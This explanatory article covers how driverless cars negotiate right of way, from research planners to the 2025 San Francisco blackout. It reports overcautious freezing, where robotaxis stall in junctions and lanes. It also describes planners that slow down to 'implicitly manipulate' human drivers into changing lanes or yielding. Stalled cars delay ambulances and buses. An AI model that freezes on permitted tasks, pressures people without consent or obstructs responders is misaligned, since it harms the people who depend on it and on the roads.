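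The result supports the idea that responding matters more than being polite or assertive in general. It applies only loosely to four-way stops, because the junctions had yield signs, so nobody had to stop. The car that always yielded also drove on once it reached the junction, without waiting for the other driver to stop completely. The Google car got stuck because it waited for a complete stop.

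Waymo has since made its cars more assertive. They used to wait if another driver reached a stop sign at the same time, according to *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", and that overly passive cars become disruptive.

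Bindley describes a Waymo at a four-way stop in San Francisco that set off alongside the car in the next lane instead of waiting its turn. She presents this as impatience, but it closely resembles the piggybacking that Nissan's researchers found drivers willing to accept. She doesn't say whether the Waymo delayed anyone, which would help to distinguish the two. Donald Norman, a design researcher, told the Times in 2015 that driverless cars had to learn the right amount of aggression, which depended on the culture.

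### Two Waymos in Miami Beach

If one car is too cautious, a more assertive driver can usually end the wait by going first, but if both cars are too cautious, there may be nobody to go first. In 2026, Miami New Times reported on a 21-second video from Miami Beach, in which two driverless Waymos had stopped at a junction close to the corner of Alton Road and Fifth Street and seemed to be in a standoff. Traffic built up behind one of them. Then one of the cars turned right, and people cheered.

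The cause is not publicly known. Waymo had not responded to the newspaper when the article appeared, and the article doesn't say when the standoff happened or whether the junction was a four-way stop. Each car may have been waiting for the other, as the person filming assumed, but cars also get stuck for other reasons. Earlier in the year, a passenger in Miami said that a Waymo had stopped across a lane for 45 minutes after reaching the edge of its service area, which had nothing to do with taking turns. Three Waymos also blocked a street in San Francisco in December 2025, but *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou, 2025) reports that two of them had already touched, and a collision is a good reason for a car to stay put.

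Identical planners could produce a standoff, however. Suppose two cars run the same software and face each other in mirror-image positions. Both planners calculate the same p, and if it is above the limit, both cars wait. If each planner then lowers p the longer the other car stands still, both estimates fall below the limit at the same moment and both cars go. Each planner detects the other car moving, p jumps, and both cars stop. The cars could repeat this for a long time with both planners working as specified.

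Something has to make the two cars behave differently. The right-hand rule does this if they are at right angles, but not if they are face to face. Cars that can exchange messages have more options. In *A Look at Motion Planning for AVs at an Intersection*, Krishnan, Aadithya and colleagues (2018) survey systems in which each car requests a time slot from a coordinator that manages the junction. They warn that such systems can fail if messages are lost. A human driver in an ordinary car couldn't request a slot.

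Random choice needs no messages. Suppose that in each round, each car moves with probability one half, independently of the other. There are four equally likely results:

- both wait (one quarter of rounds)
- both move (one quarter)
- only the first car moves (one quarter)
- only the second car moves (one quarter)

If two cars each independently move with probability one half in every round, exactly one moves in half the rounds. The deadlock then lasts two rounds on average and has about a 97% chance of ending within five. No other shared probability ends the deadlock sooner on average, because when each car moves with probability q, exactly one moves in 2 × q × (1 − q) of rounds, which is highest when q is one half.

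"Moving" has to mean edging forward. If it meant driving straight across, then in a third of all standoffs both cars would enter together before either went alone. If both cars edge forward, they can stop and try again, and a car that sees the other stay still can continue. The cars could instead wait a random length of time between rounds, so that one usually starts first. This might also help with the false starts that Brown filmed, although human drivers probably vary their timing enough already, and a slow response from the driverless car seems a likelier cause.

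### One-lane streets

On a street with room for only one car, waiting may not help, because somebody has to back up. In *Driverless cars don’t need to be in a crash*, a letter to the Los Angeles Times, Haddad describes the narrow, winding streets of Franklin Hills, where parked cars often leave a single passable lane. Drivers who meet there use hand signals to agree who will pull over, reverse, or wait in a private driveway. He complains that Waymos stall for minutes, and that everyone on his block has stories about this. The human driver then has to find a way out, often by making a three-point turn and taking a longer route home.

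This is one resident's anecdote, and it does not establish why the cars stall or how often, which Haddad himself wants data on. His explanation is plausible, though, since the arrangement depends on each driver making an offer and seeing the reply. John Lee, an engineering professor at the University of Wisconsin, raised the same difficulty about eye contact in the 2015 Times report, when he asked where the eyes are in an autonomous vehicle. Nissan's researchers proposed a display, the Intention Indicator, to show other road users what a car was about to do. That would not be enough on Haddad's street, where the car would also have to understand a driver waving it back.

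The burden is also shared less evenly than at a four-way stop. Letting another car cross first takes a few seconds, while reversing round a bend past parked cars is slow and somewhat risky. If robotaxis never back up, residents will learn to reverse whenever they meet one. The blockages will then get shorter, and a company that measures only how long its cars stand still will record an improvement, even though residents are doing all the reversing.

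## Planners and rules that write negotiation in

A driver who edges forward at a four-way stop, or offers to reverse on a narrow street, expects the other driver to respond. Engineers have tried to build the same expectation into driverless cars in two ways. One is a planner that predicts how another driver will respond to each move the car might make. The other is a formula for how much caution is reasonable, so the car doesn't have to guard against everything another driver could do.

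### A planner that expects a response

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues argued that cars tend to be defensive and hard to read when they forecast other drivers' paths and then stay out of their way. Dragan, one of the four researchers, wrote in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) that such cars never get to merge onto a highway and get stuck at four-way stops.

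Their planner first needs a model of what the other driver wants. This is a reward, R_H, a weighted sum of things drivers care about, such as keeping up speed and avoiding collisions. The team recorded people driving in a simulator and used inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the weights that make the recorded driving look close to the best available. Then, for each path r that the car might take, the planner works out the driver's best reply:

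h*(r) = the h that maximises R_H(r, h)

It chooses the path that is best for the car once the driver has replied:

r* = the r that maximises R_R(r, h*(r))

Here R_R is the car's own reward. In the notation used for crowd robots, this is a forecast p(h | r) that puts all the probability on a single reply. Like the crowd robots, the car replans after each step.

Real drivers also try to influence the car, so a full model would be a game in which each side anticipates the other. Dragan argues against using one because it takes too long to compute, it usually has several solutions with no way to tell which one the driver has in mind, and people don't reason like that in everyday tasks. In the simpler model, the driver takes the car's plan as fixed and chooses the best response to it.

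A small example with invented numbers shows what the planner calculates. Two cars travel at 12 metres per second in neighbouring lanes, and the driverless one merges g metres in front of the other. The driver would like a gap of 12 metres but dislikes slowing down. Let b be the amount by which they slow, in metres per second, and suppose that each unit of slowing opens the gap by 2 metres over the next few seconds. Their reward is

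R_H = −b² − (12 − g − 2b)²

which is highest when b = 0.4 × (12 − g). If the car leaves 5 metres, the driver slows by 2.8 metres per second and the gap opens to 10.6 metres. If it leaves 7 metres, they slow by 2.

The planner needs the 0.4, because it shows how much the reply changes when the car changes its move. In realistic traffic there is no neat formula for h*, and solving the driver's problem again for every small change of path would be slow. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis, describes a shortcut. At the driver's best reply, R_H is at a peak, so its slope with respect to h is zero. When r changes slightly, h has to shift by just enough to keep the slope at zero, which gives

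dh*/dr = −(∂²R_H/∂h²)⁻¹ × (∂²R_H/∂h∂r)

In the example, the two second derivatives are −10 and −4, and the result is −0.4. For each extra metre of gap, the driver slows by 0.4 metres per second less.

### Ten drivers in a simulator

Sadigh and colleagues' car merged in front of a human driver to make them brake, blocked two lanes to make them move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. Nobody had programmed the reversing as a signal. Dragan explains that the car's reward was higher if the other driver crossed first, and that backing up made it safer for them to go. The optimisation produced the move for that reason, though the other driver probably saw it as a courteous gesture.

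The car worked out how to influence people, but its designers gave it that goal. According to Sadigh's thesis, the car in the control condition was rewarded for avoiding collisions and travelling fast. In the experimental condition, the reward had an extra term for a particular effect on the other driver. To make the driver slow down, for example, the team subtracted the square of the driver's speed from the reward.

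The team tested the planner on ten licensed drivers, eight men and two women, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a two-dimensional simulator. People drove more slowly when the planner aimed to slow them, moved left or right as intended when the car blocked two lanes, and went first at the intersection significantly more often when that was the planner's goal. Each result was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001 or lower), but the tests draw on many measurements from the same ten people, so they are weak evidence of how drivers in general would react. The drivers' behaviour moved in the predicted direction but did not match the model exactly.

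Dragan describes a comparison with a car that treats people as obstacles. The thesis describes a comparison between two rewards, which instead tests whether a car can produce an effect on a driver when it is rewarded for doing so. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), a later version of the work, does claim that the planner is more efficient than one that treats the driver as a moving obstacle.

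### When the driver doesn't brake

Suppose the driver in the merging example is looking at a phone. The car has left a gap of 5 metres because its planner predicted that the gap would grow to 10.6, but the gap stays at 5. The 2016 planner treats its one predicted reply as certain, so it has left no margin for this case. At the next replanning step, it detects that the driver hasn't slowed and has to find a way out from the car's current position. Sadigh acknowledges in her thesis that a car on a real road would need more emphasis on safety and a model in which drivers differ.

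The later versions estimate what kind of driver the car has met. They treat a driver as likely, but not certain, to choose actions with a high reward, and update the estimate from what the driver does. Sadigh and colleagues also add a term to the car's reward for reducing its uncertainty about the driver. Optimising this reward makes the car inch forward at an intersection to see whether it can go. Google's engineers had arrived at much the same behaviour for their four-way stops. In Sadigh (2020), *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a car that senses a distracted driver doesn't merge in front of them.

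### The objection from people who yield

This kind of planner can overcorrect for freezing. In the go-or-wait game at the four-way stop, the driverless car might move first and the other driver respond. If the car goes, the other driver's best response is always to wait, because a short delay is much better than a collision. A planner that predicts this response will go every time, and it avoids getting stuck only because the other driver always gives way.

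Estimating people's driving style could make this worse. A car that can tell cautious drivers from aggressive ones has good reason to merge in front of the cautious ones, who then brake more often than other drivers.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues, including Dragan, raise a version of this objection in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018). They argue that a selfish objective did little harm while cars treated people as obstacles, because those cars stayed out of the way whatever their objective. Once cars began to plan around how people would respond to them, they started to cut people off and to inch forward at intersections to go first. The objective therefore matters more as predictions improve. In the terms used for the crowd robots, fixing p(h) exposes what is missing from the cost c.

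Some researchers want cars to influence drivers for the benefit of traffic as a whole. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018) note that driverless cars can follow one another closely, so a lane holds more vehicles if the driverless ones are next to each other. To group them, a driverless car could slow down in front of a human driver until they get impatient and change lanes. The researchers calculate that the best arrangement can at most double a road's capacity compared with the worst way of assigning vehicles to lanes. They also write that the optimisation can "implicitly manipulate" the human driver. The driver never agreed to move and cannot know why the car in front slowed.

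Each car's planner calculates the car's influence on only one person and treats everyone else's actions as fixed, because calculating more responses would take too long. When the car slows to change what the driver behind it does, the planner therefore doesn't account for the next driver back, who may have to brake suddenly.

### Charging the car for inconvenience

Sun, Zhan and colleagues answer the objection by changing the objective. Their car minimises

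C_R = C_self + λ × C_court

where C_self covers the car's own safety, comfort, speed and progress, λ sets how much courtesy matters, and C_court is the inconvenience that the car causes:

C_court = max{0, C_H − C_alt}

C_H is the other driver's cost given what the car does, and C_alt is what their cost would have been in an alternative situation. The car's own cost rises when it makes the driver worse off than in the alternative, but doesn't fall when it makes them better off. Sun, Zhan and colleagues base this on the psychological finding that people mind losses more than they value equal gains. They considered adding the driver's whole cost to the car's, but that would penalize the car for delays it had not caused, which could make it too conservative.

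The merging example shows how λ works. With the best reply, the driver's remaining cost is 0.2 × (12 − g)², and without the merge it would be zero. Suppose each metre of gap adds 0.5 units to the car's cost, because the car has to speed up to create the gap, and that the car always leaves at least 5 metres.

| λ | Gap the car leaves | How much the driver slows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 5.0 m | 2.8 m/s |
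| 0.25 | 7.0 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 1 | 10.75 m | 0.5 m/s |

In the simulations, too, more courteous cars left larger gaps and the human driver braked less. In another scenario, the car had to turn left across the path of an oncoming human driver. The selfish car turned at once and forced the driver to brake, while the courteous one waited in the middle of the intersection until the driver had passed.

The choice of alternative matters as much as λ. Sun, Zhan and colleagues try three: the car isn't there, the car does everything it can to help the driver, or the car carries on as before. All three give the same result in most of their scenarios. The results differ when a human driver wants to turn right into the path of a driverless car coming from the left. Under the first two alternatives, the driver could have turned straight away, so the car slows to let them in. Under the third, the driver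 would have had to wait anyway, so the car goes first, since continuing causes no extra inconvenience. The third alternative looks much like ordinary right of way. A designer has to choose one of the three before the formula can produce an answer, and that means deciding what drivers owe each other.

There is some evidence that people drive this way. Sun, Zhan and colleagues fitted two objectives, one with the courtesy term and one without, to 100 of 153 lane changes recorded on a Californian interstate, then used both to predict the other 53. The objective with the term produced paths closer to the real ones. This is stronger evidence than its better fit to the first 100, since adding a term tends to improve the fit anyway. But the researchers caution that copying human drivers may not give the car the right objective, and that the value of λ remains hard to set.

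A driver who fails to respond is less of a problem for a courteous car, though nobody designed the courtesy term for that purpose. If the distracted driver in the example doesn't slow at all, the car with λ = 1 still has 10.75 metres behind it, compared with 5 for the selfish car. The prediction is no safer, because the planner still assumes that it has the driver's correct cost function and that the driver will respond optimally, and it still looks only one second ahead.

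Courtesy can also bring the freezing back. If the oncoming traffic in the left-turn scenario is steady, turning would always force some driver to brake, and a car with a high λ may wait for a very long time. The car ignores the delay to drivers queuing behind it, because it is courteous to only one person. Sun, Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that being courteous to everyone on a busy road is difficult.

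### Persuading a driver to yield

The more recent *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) takes a more assertive approach. It simulates two single-lane roads that cross, with a driverless car coming from the west and a human driver from the south. Each starts about 20 metres from the crossing point at about 4 metres per second, and whichever first reaches a line 6.5 metres before that point has the right of way.

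Each driver has one of two roles. A leader goes, expecting the other to yield. A follower prepares for the worst the other might do, which in practice means yielding. The human driver keeps estimating which role the car has and may switch to the opposite one. If the car behaves like a leader for long enough, a driver who had meant to go first may decide to follow.

The planner chooses among 11 speed profiles for the next five seconds. For each one, it predicts how the driver will act at first, how the car's movement will affect the driver's view of the car, and what the driver will do after reconsidering. It must keep the predicted probability of the two vehicles coming within 7.5 metres of each other at or below 2%.

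To test what persuasion adds, He and colleagues first gave both vehicles the leader-follower model without the persuasive planner. When the human driver started as a leader, the car never went first in 1,000 runs. With the planner, it went first in 87.8% of them. The table gives further results, each from 1,000 runs. "Willingness" is the probability that the driver switches to the role that fits the car's apparent role.

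| Driver starts as | True willingness | Willingness the car assumes | Car goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% |
| Leader | 0.30 | 1.00 | 78.1% |
| Leader | 1.00 | 0.98 | 78.9% |
| Leader | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.0% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 1.00 | 96.4% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 0.95 | 38.9% |
| Follower | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.2% |

He and colleagues trace the drop between 0.98 and 0.95 to the 2% limit. If the car estimates a 5% chance that the driver will refuse to switch, any plan that depends on the switch breaks the limit, so the car doesn't try. At 0.98 the chance is exactly 2%, which the limit allows.

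The behavior in the last row looks a lot like freezing. The human driver already intends to yield, but the car assumes a willingness to yield of only 70%, so it lets the driver go first in nearly 99% of runs. This planner makes no independence assumption, but its fixed limit on risk and pessimistic estimate of cooperation together rule out every assertive plan.

An overly optimistic estimate does little harm in the simulation. When the car assumed a willingness of 1.00 and the true value was 0.30, it went first slightly less often, and there were no collisions in any of the tests. One reason may be that the simulated driver reconsiders repeatedly, and a 30% chance of giving way each round adds up to an 83% chance over five rounds. The car can also change its plan when the driver keeps coming. But the simulated driver always behaves according to some version of the model, while a real one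 might not look up at all. Assuming that everybody will give way would therefore be a poor policy on a public road, even though these results alone would favor it. He and colleagues list tests with real people as future work.

Their car's reward covers progress, effort and collisions, but not courtesy. The objection about people who yield therefore applies in full, because the car succeeds by making a driver wait who had intended to go first.

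### A fallback for improbable behaviour

A 2% limit also still allows a risk of up to 2%. Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021) point out in *SHARP* that any planner that relies on probable human behaviour can become unsafe when somebody does something improbable. A common remedy, called shielding, is to add a second controller that monitors the planner. It works out the situations from which the car could still avoid a collision whatever the other driver did within their physical limits. If the planner's next move might take the car outside those situations, the second controller overrides it, typically by braking hard or swerving.

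Hu and colleagues found that a planner that ignores the override triggers it more often than necessary. Their own planner anticipates possible overrides and avoids moves that would probably trigger them. In simulated highway overtaking, with the other driver's path taken from recordings of real traffic, it performed at least 16% better on average than a comparable planner that didn't anticipate overrides. Fewer emergency manoeuvres also mean fewer sudden stops in front of the vehicle behind.

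### A formula for reasonable caution

An override that prepares for anything physically possible may leave a car very little room in traffic. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed a narrower standard called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It uses formulas to define what a careful driver must be ready for. They wanted rules exact enough for a mathematical proof, but not so defensive that the cars would confuse other drivers and block traffic.

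The best-known formula gives the minimum distance behind another vehicle:

d_min = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × m) − v_f² / (2 × M)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car commits to braking at a rate of at least m and expects the front car to brake at a rate of at most M.

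Suppose both cars travel at 12 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, m = 4 and M = 8 metres per second squared.

| Term | What it covers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_r × ρ | Travel at the current speed before the rear car brakes | 6.00 m |
| ½ × a × ρ² | Extra travel if it was speeding up at the time | 0.25 m |
| (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × m) | Its stopping distance from the higher speed | 21.13 m |
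| −v_f² / (2 × M) | The front car's stopping distance, which the rear car can also use | −9.00 m |
| Total | | About 18.4 m |

That distance is a headway of about 1.5 seconds. Most of it comes from the assumption that the front car may brake twice as hard as the rear one, whereas both cars braked equally hard in the earlier reaction-time example.

If the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least m once its response time has passed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if everyone starts from a safe position and follows the rules, nobody causes a collision. The proof depends on other vehicles staying within the stated bounds. If the front car hits a wall and stops instantly, which no value of M allows for, a rear car that brakes at only 4 hits it at about 8.5 metres per second. A rear car that can brake at 8 would stop about 1.6 metres short. It should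 brake that hard, because m is only a minimum and the rules also require a car to avoid a collision that somebody else is causing, if it can do so without causing another.

The principle for junctions is that right of way is given, not taken. A car with priority may expect a driver who can still stop to do so, but it may not drive into the path of somebody who isn't yielding. In a simplified example, a driver creeps towards a four-way stop at 1 metre per second, with a response time of 1 second and the same values for acceleration and braking as before. That driver needs about 3.1 metres to stop. If they are further than that from the driverless car's path and it is the car's turn, the car may go. Google's test car waited for a complete stop in 2009, but under this principle the car doesn't have to. If the driver comes closer without slowing, the car has to give way, even on its turn.

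RSS only checks whether the moves a planner proposes are permitted. It can't make the car go, so a planner that never proposes entering the junction breaks none of the rules.

### Who sets the bounds

The minimum distance depends heavily on values that somebody has to choose. If the rear car expects the front car to brake at no more than 4 instead of 8, and nothing else changes, the distance falls from 18.4 metres to 9.4. If both cars can brake at 8, it is 7.8 metres. Each distance reflects a view of how bad a surprise a careful driver should prepare for, and physics alone doesn't determine which is correct.

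Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest that regulation should set the values, which can differ between human and robotic drivers or between dry and icy roads. This makes the choice public, which is an advantage over a penalty hidden in a planner's code. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined how road surfaces, slopes and the condition of the vehicle affect the following-distance formula. But allowing for the worst combination of these can make the car much less able to use the road, and in some situations no distance guarantees safety. A regulator that chose the strictest values could end up requiring the overcaution that RSS was meant to prevent.

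Other drivers are also more likely to move into large gaps. If a 5-metre car slips into the middle of an 18.4-metre gap at the same speed, it leaves about 6.7 metres in front of the driverless car, well below the minimum, so the driverless car has to brake. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it would slow from 12 to about 8.9 metres per second before the gap was large enough for its new speed. The driver behind it may have seen only an ordinary lane change further ahead. In heavy traffic this could happen every few minutes.

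Under RSS, the driver who cut in is responsible because they broke the rules by leaving too little space. That may be right, but it doesn't make the braking less frequent. Lower values would shrink the gap and attract fewer cut-ins, but they would also cover fewer emergencies.

Norms also differ between cities. A gap that seems normal on a suburban road may look like an invitation to pull in when it appears in a dense city, and drivers in some places edge out much further before they expect anybody to yield. A company could set different values for each city. The formula works equally well whether those values reflect what local drivers do, including habits that cause crashes, or what they ought to do, so the company would have to choose between them.

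A related standard, IEEE 2846, also leaves these choices open. Published by the engineering association IEEE in 2022, it sets out which kinds of assumptions about other road users a safety model for automated vehicles should include, such as how hard they might brake or accelerate and how long they might take to respond. It doesn't prescribe the numbers or require developers to use RSS, so two companies could both follow it while their cars keep very different distances. Like other IEEE standards, it is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes it binding.

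### What a collision penalty cannot express

The planner described at the start scores a path by J(r) = Σ p(h) × c(r, h), with a large penalty in c for collisions. Each proposal changes a different part of this formula. Sadigh et al. and He et al. make the forecast of h depend on r, so the car can count on a driver braking for it. Changing the collision penalty can't achieve this, because the forecast would still not include how the car's own move makes a collision less likely.

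The courtesy term changes c. A collision penalty is the same for a merge that forces another driver to brake hard as for one that driver barely notices, provided neither ends in contact. The courtesy term distinguishes them. It can also explain piggybacking at stop signs, where a driver crosses out of turn alongside another car. C_court is zero because the driver whose turn it was loses nothing, though a strict queue rule would forbid the move.

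RSS limits which combinations h the car has to be ready for. A planner with a penalty of 10,000 may stop for a 1-in-10,000 chance that a driver will do something wild, and the penalty doesn't show whether stopping is reasonable. Under RSS, the car must allow for the wild manoeuvre if it is within the bounds, and may proceed if it is not.

A car could in principle use all of these changes together, but their values have to agree, because the braking bound chosen for RSS determines how much room is left for negotiation. Suppose the driver behind in the merging example has the same half-second response time under RSS as before. With the front car's braking bound at 8, that driver needs 18.4 metres, so every merge in the courtesy table is a reckless cut-in, even the most courteous. With the bound at 4, the minimum is 9.4 metres, so the courteous merge at 10.75 metres is acceptable but the other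 two are not.

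## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

A driverless car can also stop and request human help when its software is uncertain how to proceed. Waymo's robotaxis do this by sending remote confirmation requests, which staff answer by checking the car's interpretation of a scene before it continues. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. The robotaxis sent so many requests at once that staff fell behind, and the cars waited in traffic lanes and in the middle of junctions.

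### The power cut and the suspension

PG&E, the local utility, said the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, Smart Cities Dive reported. A substation fire caused the outage, which affected about 130,000 customers. Waymo (2026) gave its own timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of two state agencies that issue robotaxi permits. Its cars detected some dead signals as early as noon and handled them without notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began sending cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal, and answers took longer.

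Fortune (2025) described videos in which some cars stopped abruptly with their hazard lights blinking and failed to cross the junction. Others stopped in the middle of it, and drivers had to swerve round them.

Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or calling them back, but the streets did not clear at once. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, puts the largest number of incident reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Tow-truck operators described towing Waymos for hours before service resumed on the afternoon of Sunday 21 December, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). At 2 p.m. that day PG&E announced that it had restored power to 114,000 customers, The Autopian reported. Waymo kept its service out of areas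 still without power.

### A rule to stop and ask

Waymo published its explanation, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), on 23 December. The company said its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that Saturday. But a car may request a confirmation check first, and the outage caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog. In its January filing, Waymo added that a car waiting for a check stays where it is until a remote agent responds.

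This failure differs from that of a planner that rates every way forward as unsafe. A car at a dead signal could have had a clear path and a rule for taking its turn, and still not have moved, because a fallback rule required it to stop and ask a remote person. A joint model of the other drivers would not have got it moving, because it was waiting for that person's answer.

The cars had reason to ask a person to check, because a signal that looks dead may be a working one that the car has misread. A car that treats a red light as a four-way stop may pull out in front of traffic that has a green light. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on an ordinary day 1 signal in 2,000 is dead. The car recognises every dead signal, but it also mistakes a working one for dead 1 time in 10,000. About 1 in 6 of its "dead" readings is then wrong, and a ten-second check by a person is well worth the delay.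 Waymo has not published its reasoning in this detail, but it said that it set up the checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution" and that they had worked in smaller outages.

A careful human driver would also have stopped at the dead signals, but only until it was their turn to go. Better sensing alone might not have prevented the stalls. It would have reduced how often the cars sent requests, so perception was part of the problem. The rest was a gap in the rule, which required a car to wait for a reply but apparently didn't specify what it should do if the reply was slow.

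### When requests outrun the staff

A check that is harmless for one car can fail for a fleet if requests arrive faster than remote staff can answer them. Waymo has not published its rates, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose 800 robotaxis are driving in the affected area and the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day the fleet sends 5 a minute, and each request is answered almost at once. In the blackout, each car needs a check after every 20 minutes of driving on average, so the fleet starts sending 40 a minute.

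Let a be the number of requests that arrive each minute and s the number that staff can clear. After t minutes the backlog is (a − s) × t, and a car that asks at that moment has to wait

wait = (a − s) × t / s

With a = 40 and s = 20, the wait equals t, so a car that requests a check half an hour into the surge waits half an hour. The wait grows as long as requests arrive faster than staff clear them, even though each check takes no longer than before.

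The formula overstates the backlog in a long outage because a waiting car sends no new requests. With a fleet of 800, the queue levels off when half the cars are stopped in the road. The other 400 then send 20 requests a minute, which is all the staff can handle, and each car that stops waits 20 minutes.

Suspending rides doesn't empty such a queue immediately. Cars returning to the depot still have to cross dead signals and can request more checks. This may be why the city received most of the reports after the suspension, though some people were probably reporting cars that had stalled earlier.

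A company can normally cover many cars with few staff because the cars rarely need help at the same time, but in a blackout hundreds of cars need help with the same problem in the same hour. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), which covers a hearing of city supervisors on 2 March, reports 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or about one for every 43. A summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, lists the ratio of operators to cars among the details that Waymo declined to disclose at the hearing, so KQED's figure may not match the number of operators on duty in December.

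The order in which staff answer the cars' requests also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. If staff clear a blocked car to proceed, it still can't move, and it may need clearance again by the time the road opens. Smith speculated that companies manage such queues badly, which could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, mentions six Waymos that blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven that blocked a road at Alamo Square. Neither source shows the order in which Waymo handled requests that night.

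### How many cars stalled

At a conference before the state commission on 9 January 2026, a Waymo representative declined to give the number of stalled vehicles, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company released some totals voluntarily. The public counts measure different things:

| Count | What it measures | Who reported it |
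|---|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. | Waymo |
| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more by those cars | Waymo |
| 62 | Stalled cars that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved | KQED, from a Waymo spokesperson |
| 42 | Separate incidents involving driverless cars, 2 p.m. to midnight | SFMTA |
| 6 | Such incidents on the previous Saturday | SFMTA |

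KQED and SFCTA both reported the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which can't be right if only 829 were in the area. Each car stopped about 1.9 times on average.

The 1,593 figure counts stops that lasted at least 120 seconds and in which the car could not proceed without outside help, as the commission defines them. This differs from the number of cars waiting for confirmation. Waymo cautioned that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion or erratic driving by other people, and that it could not always tell whether the help had been necessary. The count also leaves out waits shorter than two minutes. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

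Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dead signals, one per crossing, they would amount to less than a quarter of the 7,000 crossings, so the cars made most crossings without a long halt. The remaining stops could still cause the jams in the videos, because a single stationary car can block a lane for everyone behind it.

Little is known publicly about how long the cars stood still. The commission receives detailed reports on stops, but SFMTA cannot see them because Waymo claims confidentiality. The public delay times come from individual cases that the city recorded because somebody was stuck.

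### Blocked ambulances and a busy hotline

The fire department's records include three such cases. At 2:20 p.m., the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it before other units could get in. At 5:14 p.m., dispatchers sent an ambulance towards Natoma and 7th streets, and a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

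The third car was stopped across Grant Avenue, in front of a unit on its way to a fire. A dispatcher who called about it was on hold at 5:45 p.m. and still on hold at 5:53. At 5:46, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, apparently about the same car. At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana replied that all the locations he had sent were clear. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained the messages for a story carried by Mass Transit as *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

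The backlog does not easily explain why the car at the substation stopped, since Waymo says the backlog began more than two hours later. Either the car stopped for some other reason, or problems had started in some places before the company noticed.

Waymo's hotline was overloaded as well. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes. SFMTA estimates that they spent a large majority of that time on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers had a similar problem on 8 June 2025, during an earlier activation of the city's emergency centre, when they made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. The mayor had to text the company then too. A state law, AB 1777, gave companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

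In seven of the city's 42 incidents, Waymos blocked Muni buses or trams, delaying one by 41 minutes.

SFMTA does not claim to know the stalled cars' total effect on emergency services. Calls to 911 rose by about 40% that day, but the large majority had nothing to do with driverless cars. City staff found it difficult to separate the harm caused by the stalled cars from that caused by the power cut itself. They think their records undercount the interference, because people were busy responding to the emergency. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four such incidents.

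Waymo's response changed over the winter. In January its representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", and the company argued in a filing that month that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's new rules. At the March hearing Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, took full responsibility for "the communication gaps that occurred that evening". The city's emergency and fire departments wanted Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" alerts to its software so that cars would stay out of emergency zones. Cooper would not commit to that at the hearing, KQED reported.

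### Asking less often

Waymo's main software change was to tell the cars when a region has lost power. Waymo said this would let the cars cross dead signals "more decisively". By the end of January, it also had an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, so staff could react sooner.

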